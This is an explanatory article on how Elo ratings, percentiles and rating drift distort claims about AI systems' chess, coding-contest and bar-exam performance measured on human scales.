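# Pitfalls of expressing AI capability on human rating scales

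## What a skill rating measures

People who build and test AI systems often describe them with measures made for people. A language model may have a chess rating, or a rating on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Its test score may be reported as a percentile of human test-takers, or its makers may call it "expert level". These measures compare the model with a group of people that readers already know something about. Most of the ratings derive from a system that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, developed in the 1950s to measure the strength of American chess players.

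Reporting AI capability on human rating scales remains common in 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the announcement of an upgraded reasoning mode for the company's Gemini models, lists an "Elo of 3455 on Codeforces" among the headline results. Google computed the rating itself from 222 past contest problems, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reported a Codeforces rating of 3206 for its strongest model and ranked it 23rd among human competitors. Raw contest points are also used to compare models with humans. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, described a specialised version of the Nemotron language model that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for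 school students. It worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Gold medals started at 361.12 points, and the best human scored 498.27.

### Expected scores and updates

Chess needs a rating system because it has thousands of players in different cities, most of whom will never meet. Ten players in a room could play one another until the order is clear, as Levanzov (2026) points out in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*. Elo wanted a number for each player that would predict the result of a game between two strangers. He assumed that every player has a true strength, that performance on a given day varies around it, and that the better performance wins. Nobody can observe true strength directly, so the system estimates it from results. The United States Chess Federation adopted the system in 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, followed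 in 1970.

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength, defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. For player A against player B it is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Take a 1950 player against a 1750 player, the example in the lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). From the stronger player's side, R_B − R_A is −200, and dividing by 400 gives −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. The formula leaves open how: 76 wins and 24 losses would fit, and so would 52 wins and 48 draws.

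FIDE officials look up the expected score in a table that Elo derived from the normal distribution, rather than calculating it with the formula. FIDE's current regulations (2023) give .76 for any gap from 198 to 206 points. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older FIDE handbook page, calls the formula a close approximation to the table.

After the game, the ratings move. The update rule is

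R' = R + K(S − E)

where R is the old rating, R' the new one, S the score the player actually made and K a constant that controls how far one result can shift the rating. Suppose K is 20 for both players and the 1750 player wins. That player's expected score was 0.24 and the actual score was 1, so the rating rises by 20 × 0.76, or 15.2 points, to 1765.2. The favourite drops by the same amount, to 1934.8. The gap has shrunk from 200 points to about 170, and for a rematch the formula now gives the favourite about 73% rather than 76%. Had the favourite won, only 4.8 points would have changed hands. A draw would have moved 5.2 points to the weaker player.

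FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, until they have completed events with at least 30 games, and for most players under 18. It sets K at 20 for others below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. K varies because a few games add more to what is known about a player with no record than about a grandmaster who has played a thousand. Players whose ratings are too high score less than E on average and lose points until E falls to match their average score.

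The update rule suits people, who play a handful of games between updates, but works badly for machines that play hundreds. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) gives the example of a program rated 1250 that wins 65% of its games against an opponent also rated 1250. A 65% score implies a lead of about 108 points, so the program's rating should be about 1358. But if the rule processes 400 such games in one batch with a K of 116, it returns 8210. The rule calculates the expected score from the old rating for the whole batch, so the error grows with every game. FIDE guards against this by reducing K whenever K times the number of games would exceed 700. Anyone rating an AI system from a large batch of games needs a similar fix, or has to fit all the results together instead of updating step by step.

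### The model underneath

Elo's formula is a rescaled form of the Bradley-Terry model, a general statistical model for contests between two sides. That model gives each player a positive strength, here written Q, and sets the chance that A beats B at

P = Q_A / (Q_A + Q_B)

Players of equal strength have even chances of winning, and a player with three times the opponent's strength wins 75% of the time. As Wise explains, "strength" in this model has only an operational definition, as whatever raises the odds of success.

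Now line up some players so that each beats the one below 75% of the time. Their strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, which soon becomes unwieldy. Taking logarithms turns the equal ratios into equal steps, and that is what a rating is. Elo's version sets Q = 10^(R/400). Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, divide top and bottom by 10^(R_A/400), and the expected-score formula comes out. A 400-point lead therefore stands for ten times the strength, which means odds of ten to one, or about 91%. (Put an exam question in the opponent's place and the same equation is the simplest model in item response theory, the statistics of educational testing.)

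Draws are a patch. Bradley-Terry has only winners and losers, and chess federations simply count a draw as half a win.

The 400 is a convention too. American chess already used rating classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a one-class lead to correspond to an expected score of 75%. A lead of 190.85 points gives that score, but 200 and 400 are easier to remember, so a 200-point lead gives 76% instead.

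### An arbitrary zero and a fixed step

Only the difference R_B − R_A enters the formula. If every player's rating rose by 500 points, taking the world champion from 2850 to 3350, every expected score and every later gain or loss would stay the same. Game results therefore cannot show where the scale's zero should be.

Somebody has to choose a reference point for a rating scale. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 for its average registered club player. Levanzov calls that choice arbitrary, and FIDE also calls its own scale arbitrary. An anchor is a player, test item or system with a fixed value from which the rest of a scale can be read. FIDE's procedure for rating newcomers includes a small anchor in the form of two imaginary opponents rated 1800. The procedure averages their ratings with those of the newcomer's real opponents, counts a draw against each imaginary opponent, and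 converts the overall percentage score into a rating difference. Someone who scores 3½ out of 5 against opponents all rated 1900 enters the list at 1973. The imaginary opponents' ratings never change, but the rest of the calculation depends on the real opponents' ratings at the time, which depended on their own opponents' ratings, and so on through the whole rating pool, the set of players whose results against one another fix the scale.

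Although the zero is arbitrary, a step is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Degrees Celsius form one, since the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 70 to 80. On an Elo scale, equal rating gaps represent equal odds, so a 1200 player should score 76% against a 1000 player, and a 2800 player should score the same against a 2600 player. The University at Buffalo notes use this to measure the depth of chess, counting eleven 200-point steps from an adult beginner at about 600 to the world champion, and four more from the best humans to the best chess programs.

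Ratios between skill ratings are meaningless. A player rated 3000 is not twice as good as one rated 1500, just as 30 degrees is not twice as hot as 15. By definition, equal differences in rating correspond to equal odds of winning, but they need not correspond to equal differences in anything else, such as hours of study, knowledge of the game or, for a machine, computing power.

Strictly speaking, real ratings don't have this property. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and human votes between the answers of rival language models. For most of the sets, they estimated ratings from some of the games, then checked on the rest whether knowing both players' ratings gave better predictions than knowing only the difference between them. It did, which couldn't happen if only the difference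 mattered. The model failed on all eight sets, though the language-model votes needed a variant of the test. Some of the sets are very large (the Go set has 426,000 players), so the test could detect departures from the model too small to matter much in practice.

The same experiments also give a reason to keep using Elo. Tang and colleagues compared it with more flexible systems using a standard measure of prediction error, on which lower is better and predicting even odds for every game scores 0.693. On tennis, Elo scored 0.624, a system that gives each player several numbers scored 0.637, and using each pair's past record against each other scored 0.682. They attribute this to most players having few games on file, since a simple model with one number per player learns faster from limited data than a more complex one. The flexible systems could do better when data were plentiful, and they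 did slightly better on a dataset from the card game Hearthstone with 27 competitors and about 4,600 games each.

### What the number predicts

A rating supports predictions about how a player will score against others in the same pool, under the same rules. Those rules include thinking time. FIDE counts a game toward a player's standard rating only if each player has at least two hours when the higher-rated player is at 2400 or above, 90 minutes when that player is between 1800 and 2399, and an hour otherwise. A rating earned in such games is stronger evidence about slow chess than about five-minute chess, and it guarantees nothing about how a player would score if allowed to consult a computer.

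A rating also does not measure skill in general. Levanzov separates a chess player's abilities (opening knowledge, positional understanding, calculation, steady nerves) from the results they produce, and only the results enter the formula. Two players with the same rating may therefore have quite different strengths. Similarly, a Codeforces rating reflects results on short, self-contained problems with a clear test for success. It does not show whether a model can maintain a large, messy program for a year.

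Small rating gaps deserve little weight, even between players in the same pool. Wise notes that reliably detecting a 20-point lead takes hundreds of games. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a rating of 3206 for the company's model and 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If these are read as Elo ratings, the expected score is 55–45, and DeepSeek sensibly described the two models as comparable.

Developers use these units anyway because they are familiar. Chess players know how strong a 2000-rated opponent is, programmers know roughly what kind of competitor is rated 3200 on Codeforces, and neither group needs to learn a new benchmark. Wise calls it "natural" to put AI on the same Elo scale as humans, and gives as an example the 5185 rating attributed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind.

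That figure also shows a second attraction of ratings, which is that they have no ceiling. A test marked out of 100 stops being informative once systems score 99, and even the olympiad in informatics ends at 600 points, but a rating can keep rising as long as there are opponents left to beat. The best chess programs are rated above 3600, some 800 points above the best humans. At that distance, though, games against people give almost no information about a program's strength. A 2800 player should score about one point in a hundred games against a 3600 program and about one in three hundred against a 3800 program, so it would take a very long match against humans to tell the two programs apart. In practice, such ratings have to come from games between programs.

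The third attraction is forecasting. A rating is already a prediction about the next game, and a series of ratings can be plotted against time and extended to estimate the year in which machines will pass the best human or reach a level that worries regulators. Extending the trend requires more of the scale than predicting a single game does. The 200 points between 1500 and 1700 must represent the same gain in skill as the 200 between 3300 and 3500, and a rating of 2800 must represent the same skill at the start of the trend line as at the end.

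## How a rating depends on the pool of players

Only differences between ratings predict results, so if two groups of players never meet, ratings can be accurate within each group but not comparable between them. The University at Buffalo lecture notes give the example of an isolated region where everyone is underrated by 200 points. Ratings there still correctly predict results between local players, so nobody in the region can notice the error until one of them plays someone from elsewhere.

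### Joining two pools

Suppose a chess club rates people, a server rates programs, and each sets its average rating at 1500. A person rated 1900 at the club and a program rated 1900 on the server might be evenly matched, or one might be much stronger, and we can't tell which from games played within each pool.

Then three club members, rated 1650, 1800 and 1950 at the club, play 30 games each on the server. Their server ratings are 1360, 1560 and 1730, which are lower by 290, 240 and 220 points, or 250 on average. Adding 250 to every server rating aligns the two scales. The program rated 1900 on the server would be rated 2150 at the club, and it should score about 81% against the person rated 1900 there.

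We can estimate the uncertainty of the 250-point offset with a standard formula that *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) also uses. The standard error of a rating is about 174 divided by the square root of the sum of E(1 − E) over all games, where E is the expected score in each game. For 30 evenly matched games, the sum is 7.5 and the standard error is 63 points. Averaging over three players reduces it to 37, so the true offset could easily lie anywhere between 180 and 320, even if the club ratings are exact. A million more games among the programs would hardly narrow that range, because only games between the two pools provide information about the offset.

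The calculation also assumes that the three members play as well against programs as against people, and that one offset fits the whole scale. The second assumption looks doubtful because the members span 300 points at the club and 370 on the server. Gaps between server ratings may therefore need to be shrunk by about a fifth to match the club's. This would lower the estimate for the 1900 program only modestly, from 2150 to 2084. For a program rated 2600 on the server, far above all three members, it would lower the estimate from 2850 to 2651. Three players are too few to determine which method is more accurate.

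### 2895 against people, 2299 against bots

A real example is a chess program that a team at Google DeepMind released in February 2024. It does not search, whereas ordinary engines examine many continuations before each move. The program, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The team took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had a strong engine, Stockfish 16, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained the network to predict those estimates. In play, it picks the move with the highest prediction. The paper first circulated under the title "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search".

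The team measured the network's strength in blitz, or fast chess, on Lichess. The network's rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against bots, the accounts that programs play under.

If the network's two ratings were on a single scale, the 596-point gap between them would mean that the network should score 97% against itself. The ratings also fall on either side of 2500, the FIDE rating a player needs to become a grandmaster. A rule that took effect at "grandmaster level" would therefore apply to this program or not depending on which opponents its developers had chosen.

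Mixing ratings from the two pools also distorts the comparison between the model and Stockfish 16, which produced its training data. At the time limit used for that data, Stockfish had a rating of 2713 against bots. The model's rating of 2895 against humans is 182 points higher, which suggests that it had overtaken Stockfish. Within the bot pool, the model is rated 414 points below Stockfish and should score about 8% against it.

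Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people tend to resign hopeless positions, while bots play on, and the network is bad at finishing won games. It sorts winning chances into 128 bins, so when it is far ahead, many moves fall in the top bin, and it may switch between them without making progress until the game is drawn. The team had Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions, which should have reduced the problem. Second, people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two pools are poorly linked and their ratings may not be comparable. Third, a chess master who reviewed the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may exploit more effectively than people do.

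Only poor linking would be a fault in the scale. The other explanations would mean that the network does better against people than against bots. The published ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the 270-million-parameter network is the only player in the study with a rating against people. With only one shared player, an offset between the pools cannot be distinguished from a peculiarity of that player. Rating a few engines in both pools would have helped a good deal.

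A critic on the forum LessWrong went after the 2895 in *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*. The figure rested on about 150 games, and the opponents were an unusual crowd. Lichess does not pair people with bots in its normal matchmaking; a person has to go to a list of bots and challenge one. The critic had no good idea of who does that. (A commenter suggested people who find it less upsetting to lose to a machine.)

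The critic also objected that a Lichess rating is not a FIDE rating. The critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings for the same skill, with a wider gap at the top, where Magnus Carlsen's Lichess peak is 500 points above his FIDE peak. Subtracting 250 points from the network's 2895 gives 2645, which is comfortably grandmaster level, but subtracting 500 gives 2395, which is below it. Another commenter, a regular Lichess player, did not share these doubts and put most grandmasters at 2600 to 2800 in blitz there. A third wanted the claim restricted to blitz, because extra thinking time helps a human opponent but not a program that does no search.

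One of the paper's authors replied that the program had by then lost only 2 of 365 games, against opponents from beginners to grandmasters, and had beaten one grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. The author added that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. If so, the wins over them deserved more credit than Lichess gave. The critic accepted this and put a correction at the top of the post.

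The 6–0 result is decent evidence about blitz, since two equal players would produce it at most once in 64 matches. It is less decisive than it looks, because the team had played several grandmasters and the author said only that it had beaten "some". Even taken alone, six straight wins are consistent with an expected score as low as 61%, or a lead of 75 points. "Grandmaster strength in blitz, against people" seems a fair reading of the whole exchange and is better supported than the figure of 2895. The paper itself restricts its claim to human opponents.

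The same problem arises between pools that contain no people. The team also ran a private tournament among engines and set its scale by giving the network its Lichess bot rating of 2299, so the two scales are guaranteed to agree only for the network. Leela Chess Zero, with search, is rated 2858 in the tournament and 2620 against bots on Lichess, while the fast version of Stockfish is rated 2711 and 2713. Leela is therefore 147 points ahead of Stockfish in the tournament and 93 behind on Lichess. The paper gives no error margins for the Lichess figures, and some of this difference may be noise, but adding the same number to every rating in one list would not make it match the other.

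### What 365 games can establish

A record of 2 losses in 365 games shows that a program beats most of the people it plays, but it is a surprisingly weak basis for a rating.

The author gave no count of draws, so this calculation treats the other 363 games as wins. It also assumes, for simplicity, that all the opponents had the same rating. The score is then 99.5%, which puts the program about 904 points above them. The lead would be 1,024 points with one loss instead of two, and 782 points with four. With no losses, the formula gives no finite lead. The estimate therefore depends on a couple of games, and a disconnection or a slip of the mouse could change it by more than 100 points.

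The formula for the standard error leads to the same conclusion. A game between equals adds 0.25 to the sum of E(1 − E), while a game with a 99.5% favourite adds about 0.005. All 365 games together therefore provide as much information as eight games between equals. The standard error is 123 points, but it would have been 18 if the program had played all 365 games against its equals.

In practice the opponents varied widely, so the games against the strongest of them provided nearly all the information behind the rating. An outsider would most like to know who those opponents were, how hard they tried, and whether their ratings were accurate. Lichess calculates its ratings by a different method, Glicko-2, but no method can get much information from a result that was almost certain in advance.

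### Engine lists and human ratings

The link between human ratings and the ratings of the best chess programs has the same weakness. Volunteers run large tournaments among programs and publish the results as rating lists. On 16 May 2026, the blitz list of one such group, CCRL (2026), drew on 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs and ranked Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792, give or take 10 points. That margin applies only to Stockfish's rating relative to other programs, because no people play in the tournament.

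People and programs once played each other seriously. In 2000 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps one of the older engine lists, calibrated its ratings with games against humans. In a December 2021 forum thread, *elo ratings in stockfish*, Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the engine Komodo, estimated that the Swedish list had been about 65 points too high, based on the results of top players two decades earlier.

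Two well-informed participants in the thread, both with real data, also differed by more than 170 points on the human-scale strength of a single program, Shredder 12. The Swedish list rated it 3104 on one old computer and 2983 on a slower one. Frank Quisinsky calculated 2728 from games between people and programs that he had collected for more than 35 years. Kaufman thought it was at least 2900, because Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, both rated around 2800 at the time, had only drawn matches with weaker programs between 2001 and 2004. He suggested that the results might differ because ordinary users had played against randomly chosen openings and the champions against carefully prepared ones.

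Even that sort of argument isn't possible for today's engines. In their FAQ, the Stockfish developers say it is almost impossible to give the program a rating on the human scale, because people so rarely score a point against it. They also warn that ratings are hard to compare between lists with different opponents, and that lists with different anchors cannot be compared at all. They mention that Stockfish 15.1 exceeded 4000 on some lists, more than 200 points above CCRL's rating for the later version 17.1.

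Rating gaps also depend on the opening positions. Top engines draw nearly every game from a balanced start. A result of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing match victory, but it corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. Organisers can instead start games from lopsided positions, which produces fewer draws and larger rating gaps between the same two programs.

Kaufman takes it as known that engine rating lists overstate gaps in human terms, as in the stretched server scale above. He asked the thread whether the gap between Stockfish set to 1500 and Stockfish set to 2500 is right for human opponents, but nobody there could tell him.

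Those settings matter because researchers now use them as benchmarks. Stockfish can play below full strength at a rating the user requests. When the developers added this feature in July 2019, they tied its scale to CCRL through a single engine rated about 2000. In a note preserved in NextChessMove's log of changes to the program, *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), they described the ratings as mostly about internal consistency and the link to CCRL as "a bit weak".

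### Language models rated through engines

It is hard to find enough people to play hundreds of games against a language model, but evaluators can instead use engines with assigned ratings, which can play as many games as needed. The resulting number looks like a human rating, but only the evidence behind the engines' assigned ratings connects it to human players.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained several chess models and had each play 1,000 games against each of eleven Stockfish levels, with assigned ratings from 1320 to 2788. Their own version of the DeepMind network, trained more briefly than the original, was rated 2682. They compare this with the original's published 2895 and attribute the shortfall to the shorter training. But the original was rated 2895 against people and only 2299 against bots, and compared with the bot rating, the less-trained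 version is 383 points stronger. Measuring the effect of the shorter training would require putting the ratings on one scale first. In the same appendix, they place another of their models, rated 2630, above roughly 90% of human grandmasters, but then add that these ratings are not directly comparable to FIDE's.

Kolasani and colleagues linked their scale to chess.com, a website with over 200 million members. The language models played against Dragon 1, a version of the chess engine Komodo. According to its documentation, its lowest level is rated about 250 on chess.com, and each further level is rated 125 points higher. The strongest language model they rated this way was o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, on its low-effort setting. Its rating was 758, a little above the average of 611 for chess.com members.

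Two of the paper's results can be used to check whether the assigned ratings are consistent with each other. The model scored 71.9% against level 5 (rated 750) and 3.0% against level 10 (rated 1375). Before the paper's correction for the model always playing Black, the first result implies a rating of about 913 and the second about 771. The overall estimate of 758 is below both, so the model must have done worse against some of the weaker levels than a 758 player should. Either Dragon's levels are not evenly spaced for this opponent, or a single number can't describe the model's strength.

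Another contest put o3 far higher. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform ran a chess event for language models and based its final list on more than 40 games per pairing. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok, 1395. On a single scale, a player rated 1686 would be expected to score 99.5% against one rated 758. Some of the gap may reflect stronger play, since Kolasani and colleagues used the low-effort setting and had the model call tools to see the board and make its move, while the Kaggle models worked from text alone. But the anchors also differ, so nobody can say how many of the 928 points reflect stronger play. For the same reason, a forecaster should not draw a trend line from one project's number to the other's. Comparisons within the Kaggle list are safer. For example, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking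 with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top places, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

An engine that plays like a person might be a better link. Maia is a family of engines trained on human games to predict the moves of players at a given level. The website ChessBenchLLM uses Maia engines and a player that moves at random to tie its language models to Lichess ratings for slower games. It sets the random player's rating at 400, the lowest possible on Lichess, rather than measuring it. Dragon's lowest level has an assigned rating 150 points below that, but a commercial engine seems unlikely to play worse than random moves.

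Some results can be reported without converting them to a human rating. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at human amateur level, and that some lost to random play. Maia-1100 copies the typical moves of 1100-rated players and may not score exactly as they do, but anyone can rerun the match against the same engine, even if ratings in the player pool change.

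### Percentiles and their reference groups

A percentile also depends on the pool, and readers often aren't told what the pool is. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated percentiles from the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024. A rating of 1073 was the median, 1603 the 90th percentile and 2157 the 99th. The lowest 14% of users had ratings between 348 and 437, which may reflect people who entered a contest or two and gave up.

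OpenAI's o1-mini, rated 1578 in the same study, was at about the 89th percentile of users, but that percentile depends on which users are counted. Counting only users rated above 1000, which removes the bottom 45%, puts the same rating at about the 80th percentile. Among the top quarter of users, those rated above 1382, it is at about the 57th. Among users rated at least 1900, who may enter the hardest division, it would rank last.

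Percentiles stop being useful at the top of the scale, where a good amateur and the strongest competitor in the world are both "better than 99% of competitors". The best user had a rating of 4009, so the top 1% covers more than 1,800 rating points, about as many as the range from the first percentile to the 99th.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, traced the likely origin to unofficial charts based on the February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and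 they score well below first-time candidates. Martínez took the reported score of 298 as given and compared it with other groups:

| Reference group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

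The last two rows are estimates. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution, whose spread Martínez inferred partly from New York pass rates. For the overall result among those who passed, the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results section gives the 45th. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper, because an average of 287.6 among first-timers, a pass mark of 270 and a 62nd-percentile score of 298 together imply about the 45th percentile. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers behind the original bar exam test rejected the re-analysis. Martínez also questioned how they had graded the essays, and grading them differently could change the score itself.

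The right row depends on the question. The last row is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, since nearly all lawyers have passed the exam. No reference group is needed to tell whether the model would pass. Its score of 298 is above the most common pass mark, 270, which is the same in February and July.

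## Rating inflation and deflation

A rating pool also changes over time, as players join, improve and retire. Rating inflation is a rise over time in the rating that corresponds to a given level of skill, and rating deflation is a fall. Chess players sometimes use "inflation" to mean that a given rating earns a lower place in the world ranking than it once did. Regan, Macieja and Haworth distinguish between rank and skill as meanings of a rating in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov topped the list at 2695, and thirty years later 45 players were rated 2700 or higher. A 2700 rating had become less exclusive, but if all 45 played as well as Karpov had, the scale had not drifted. Forecasts and thresholds depend on ratings as a measure of skill.

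### How a scale drifts

When two players with the same K meet, one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a newcomer with a true strength of 1600 joins a club of 20 correctly rated players and is given a starting rating of 1400. The newcomer climbs by nearly 200 points, which come from the other members. Everyone ends up about 10 points underrated, although nobody has become worse at chess. If the newcomer's K is 40 and the members' K is 20, the members lose only half of what the newcomer gains, and everyone ends up about 5 points underrated.

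Improvement after joining has the same effect. If all 21 players improve by 200 points together, their ratings stay the same, and the scale has deflated by 200. Levanzov explains that juniors in isolated countries become underrated this way. A high K for juniors helps only when they play adults. Two improving juniors with a K of 40 just exchange points with each other, which Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, considers the biggest remaining weakness in FIDE's system. Chess Scotland addresses this by giving both players points when two equally rated juniors draw.

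Rating drift can become permanent when players leave the pool. According to lecture notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), players leave with more points than they brought in, especially near the top. Someone who enters at 1400 and retires at 2000 takes 600 points out of the pool. Had the same player stayed and declined with age, other players would have won some of those points back. But overrated newcomers who lose a few games and quit leave points behind.

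Lower rating floors can push the scale either way. FIDE lowered its floor from 2200 in 1971 to 1000 by the 2010s, according to vladchess in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*. Levanzov attributes part of the inflation of the 1990s and 2000s to the lower floors, while Sonas attributes the later deflation to a large number of low-rated newcomers. Both accounts could be right. Sonas found that players whose first rating was 2000 or more tended to lose points in their next 15 games, so they had started too high. Those who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in 2010–2013. The two groups roughly cancelled out at that time, since 46% of new ratings fell between 1600 and 1899. From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and the two groups no longer cancelled out.

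Until 2020, new Codeforces accounts started at 1500. They now start at a displayed 0 and receive bonuses totaling 1400 over their first six contests, while the site's calculations treat them as 1400 players from the beginning. The first bonus is 500 points, so someone who does badly in their first contest then has a displayed rating of about 400. That probably explains the cluster between 348 and 437 in the percentiles that Quan and colleagues calculated, so a displayed 400 is weak evidence of a player's skill.

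Contestants who secretly submit a language model's solutions would deflate a contest's rating pool, much as underrated newcomers do. An account that enters at 1400 and performs at 3000 takes points from honest competitors. A model later rated against those competitors would get too low a rating.

Rules for games between unevenly matched players also affect ratings. FIDE normally counts a rating gap of more than 400 points as 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. In 2010 and 2011, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored more than 95% in such games and so gained points from lower-rated players. FIDE limited the rule to one game per tournament in 2022 and lifted that limit in 2024. From October 2025, it removed the cap for players rated 2650 or more, according to the chronology in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. A top player who beats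 someone rated 600 points lower now gains 0.2 points instead of 0.8. When the best human's rating is used as a benchmark for AI over time, changes in that benchmark may therefore partly reflect changes in the rules.

### FIDE's correction of March 2024

By 2023 the drift had distorted the scale. According to Sonas, players with a 200-point advantage had scored 68% over the previous five years, while FIDE's table predicts 76%. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like 1144 players, and players rated near 2000 performed like 1731 players. A listed gap of 1,000 points therefore corresponded to a real gap of about 590. Sonas measured this eight or ten ways and found each time that real differences in the 1000 to 2000 range were about 60% of the listed ones. He thinks "downward expansion" describes the problem more accurately than "deflation".

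On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

A player rated 1000 went to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700 and one rated 1900 to 1940. This multiplied all rating gaps below 2000 by 0.6. About 350,000 players gained points, and close to 70,000 rated above 2000 did not, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. FIDE said it was correcting deflation caused by earlier rule changes. To slow further drift, it also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400 and added the two imaginary 1800-rated opponents to the calculation of first ratings.

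A rule written in February 2024 might have required extra safeguards once an AI system played chess at 1800 FIDE. On 1 March, everyone rated between 1667 and 1799 rose to 1800 or higher without playing a game, and a system of the same strength would have done so too. To keep its meaning, the rule would have needed a threshold of 1880 or a reference to the rating list from a particular date, which amounts to freezing the scale. A threshold of 2500 would not have needed to change that day, but Sonas expected more players to cross 2000 in the following months as the added points spread upward.

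The correction left about a third of the discrepancy in place when Sonas replayed the games of 2022 and 2023 with compressed ratings. FIDE's procedure for readmitting players who had dropped below the new floor of 1400 then did not work properly. *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) describes how FIDE reprocessed past results to fix this, which may have altered other players' ratings too. vladchess found that the average rating still fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. But about 3,500 new players joined each month, many with low ratings, and they would pull the average down even if every rating were accurate.

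Counting strong players is no more conclusive. Every January list since 2010 has had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, and Sonas takes the lack of growth as a sign that deflation has reached the masters. Regan, Macieja and Haworth had predicted a similar plateau without any deflation. They modelled the number of masters with the S-shaped curve that biologists use for populations with limited resources, and the curve levelled off at about 22,250. Levanzov found that the number of players above 2700 fell from about 45 to 32 in a decade. That fits deflation better, but a count can't show whether the players got weaker or the scale moved.

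Game results revealed the stretching, but only evidence from outside those results can show whether the whole scale has shifted up or down.

### Rating the moves

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, looked for that evidence in the moves. They had an engine, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position of more than 6,000 games. They skipped the first eight turns and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Then they fitted a model of how players choose:

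p_i = p_0^(a_i), where a_i = e^((δ_i/s)^c)

p_0 is the chance that the player chooses the best move, p_i is the chance of choosing alternative i, and δ_i is how much worse that alternative is, in pawns, scaled down when one side is already ahead. The chances must add up to 1, which determines p_0. Two numbers are fitted to describe the player. The sensitivity, s, is smaller for players who notice small differences, and the consistency, c, is larger for players who avoid bad moves. Under the published fits, in a level position with only two moves, one of them a pawn worse, a 2700 player finds the better move about 90% of the time and a 1600 player about 79%.

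A later version of the method converts s and c into an Elo-style number. It calculates the average error, e, that the fitted player would make on a fixed set of positions, and then

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × e

An average error of 0.0572 gives a rating of about 2690. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+* explains that the calculation does not use the player's raw error rate because the player's games may have been unusually easy or hard. Another advantage is the larger sample. Fifty games are a busy year for a professional, according to Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), but they contain well over a thousand decisions.

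Regan, Macieja and Haworth compared players with the same official rating in three periods:

| Official rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, the earlier players would have higher intrinsic ratings than the later ones. They do in the top two rows, by about 20 points, but in the bottom two rows their intrinsic ratings are 29 and 47 points lower. These differences amount to less than two points a year in either direction, and all are far smaller than the 150 points of inflation that people commonly alleged, according to the University at Buffalo notes. This doesn't contradict Sonas, because the comparison stops in 2009 and covers only strong players, while the worst distortion Sonas found came later and among players rated below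 2000.

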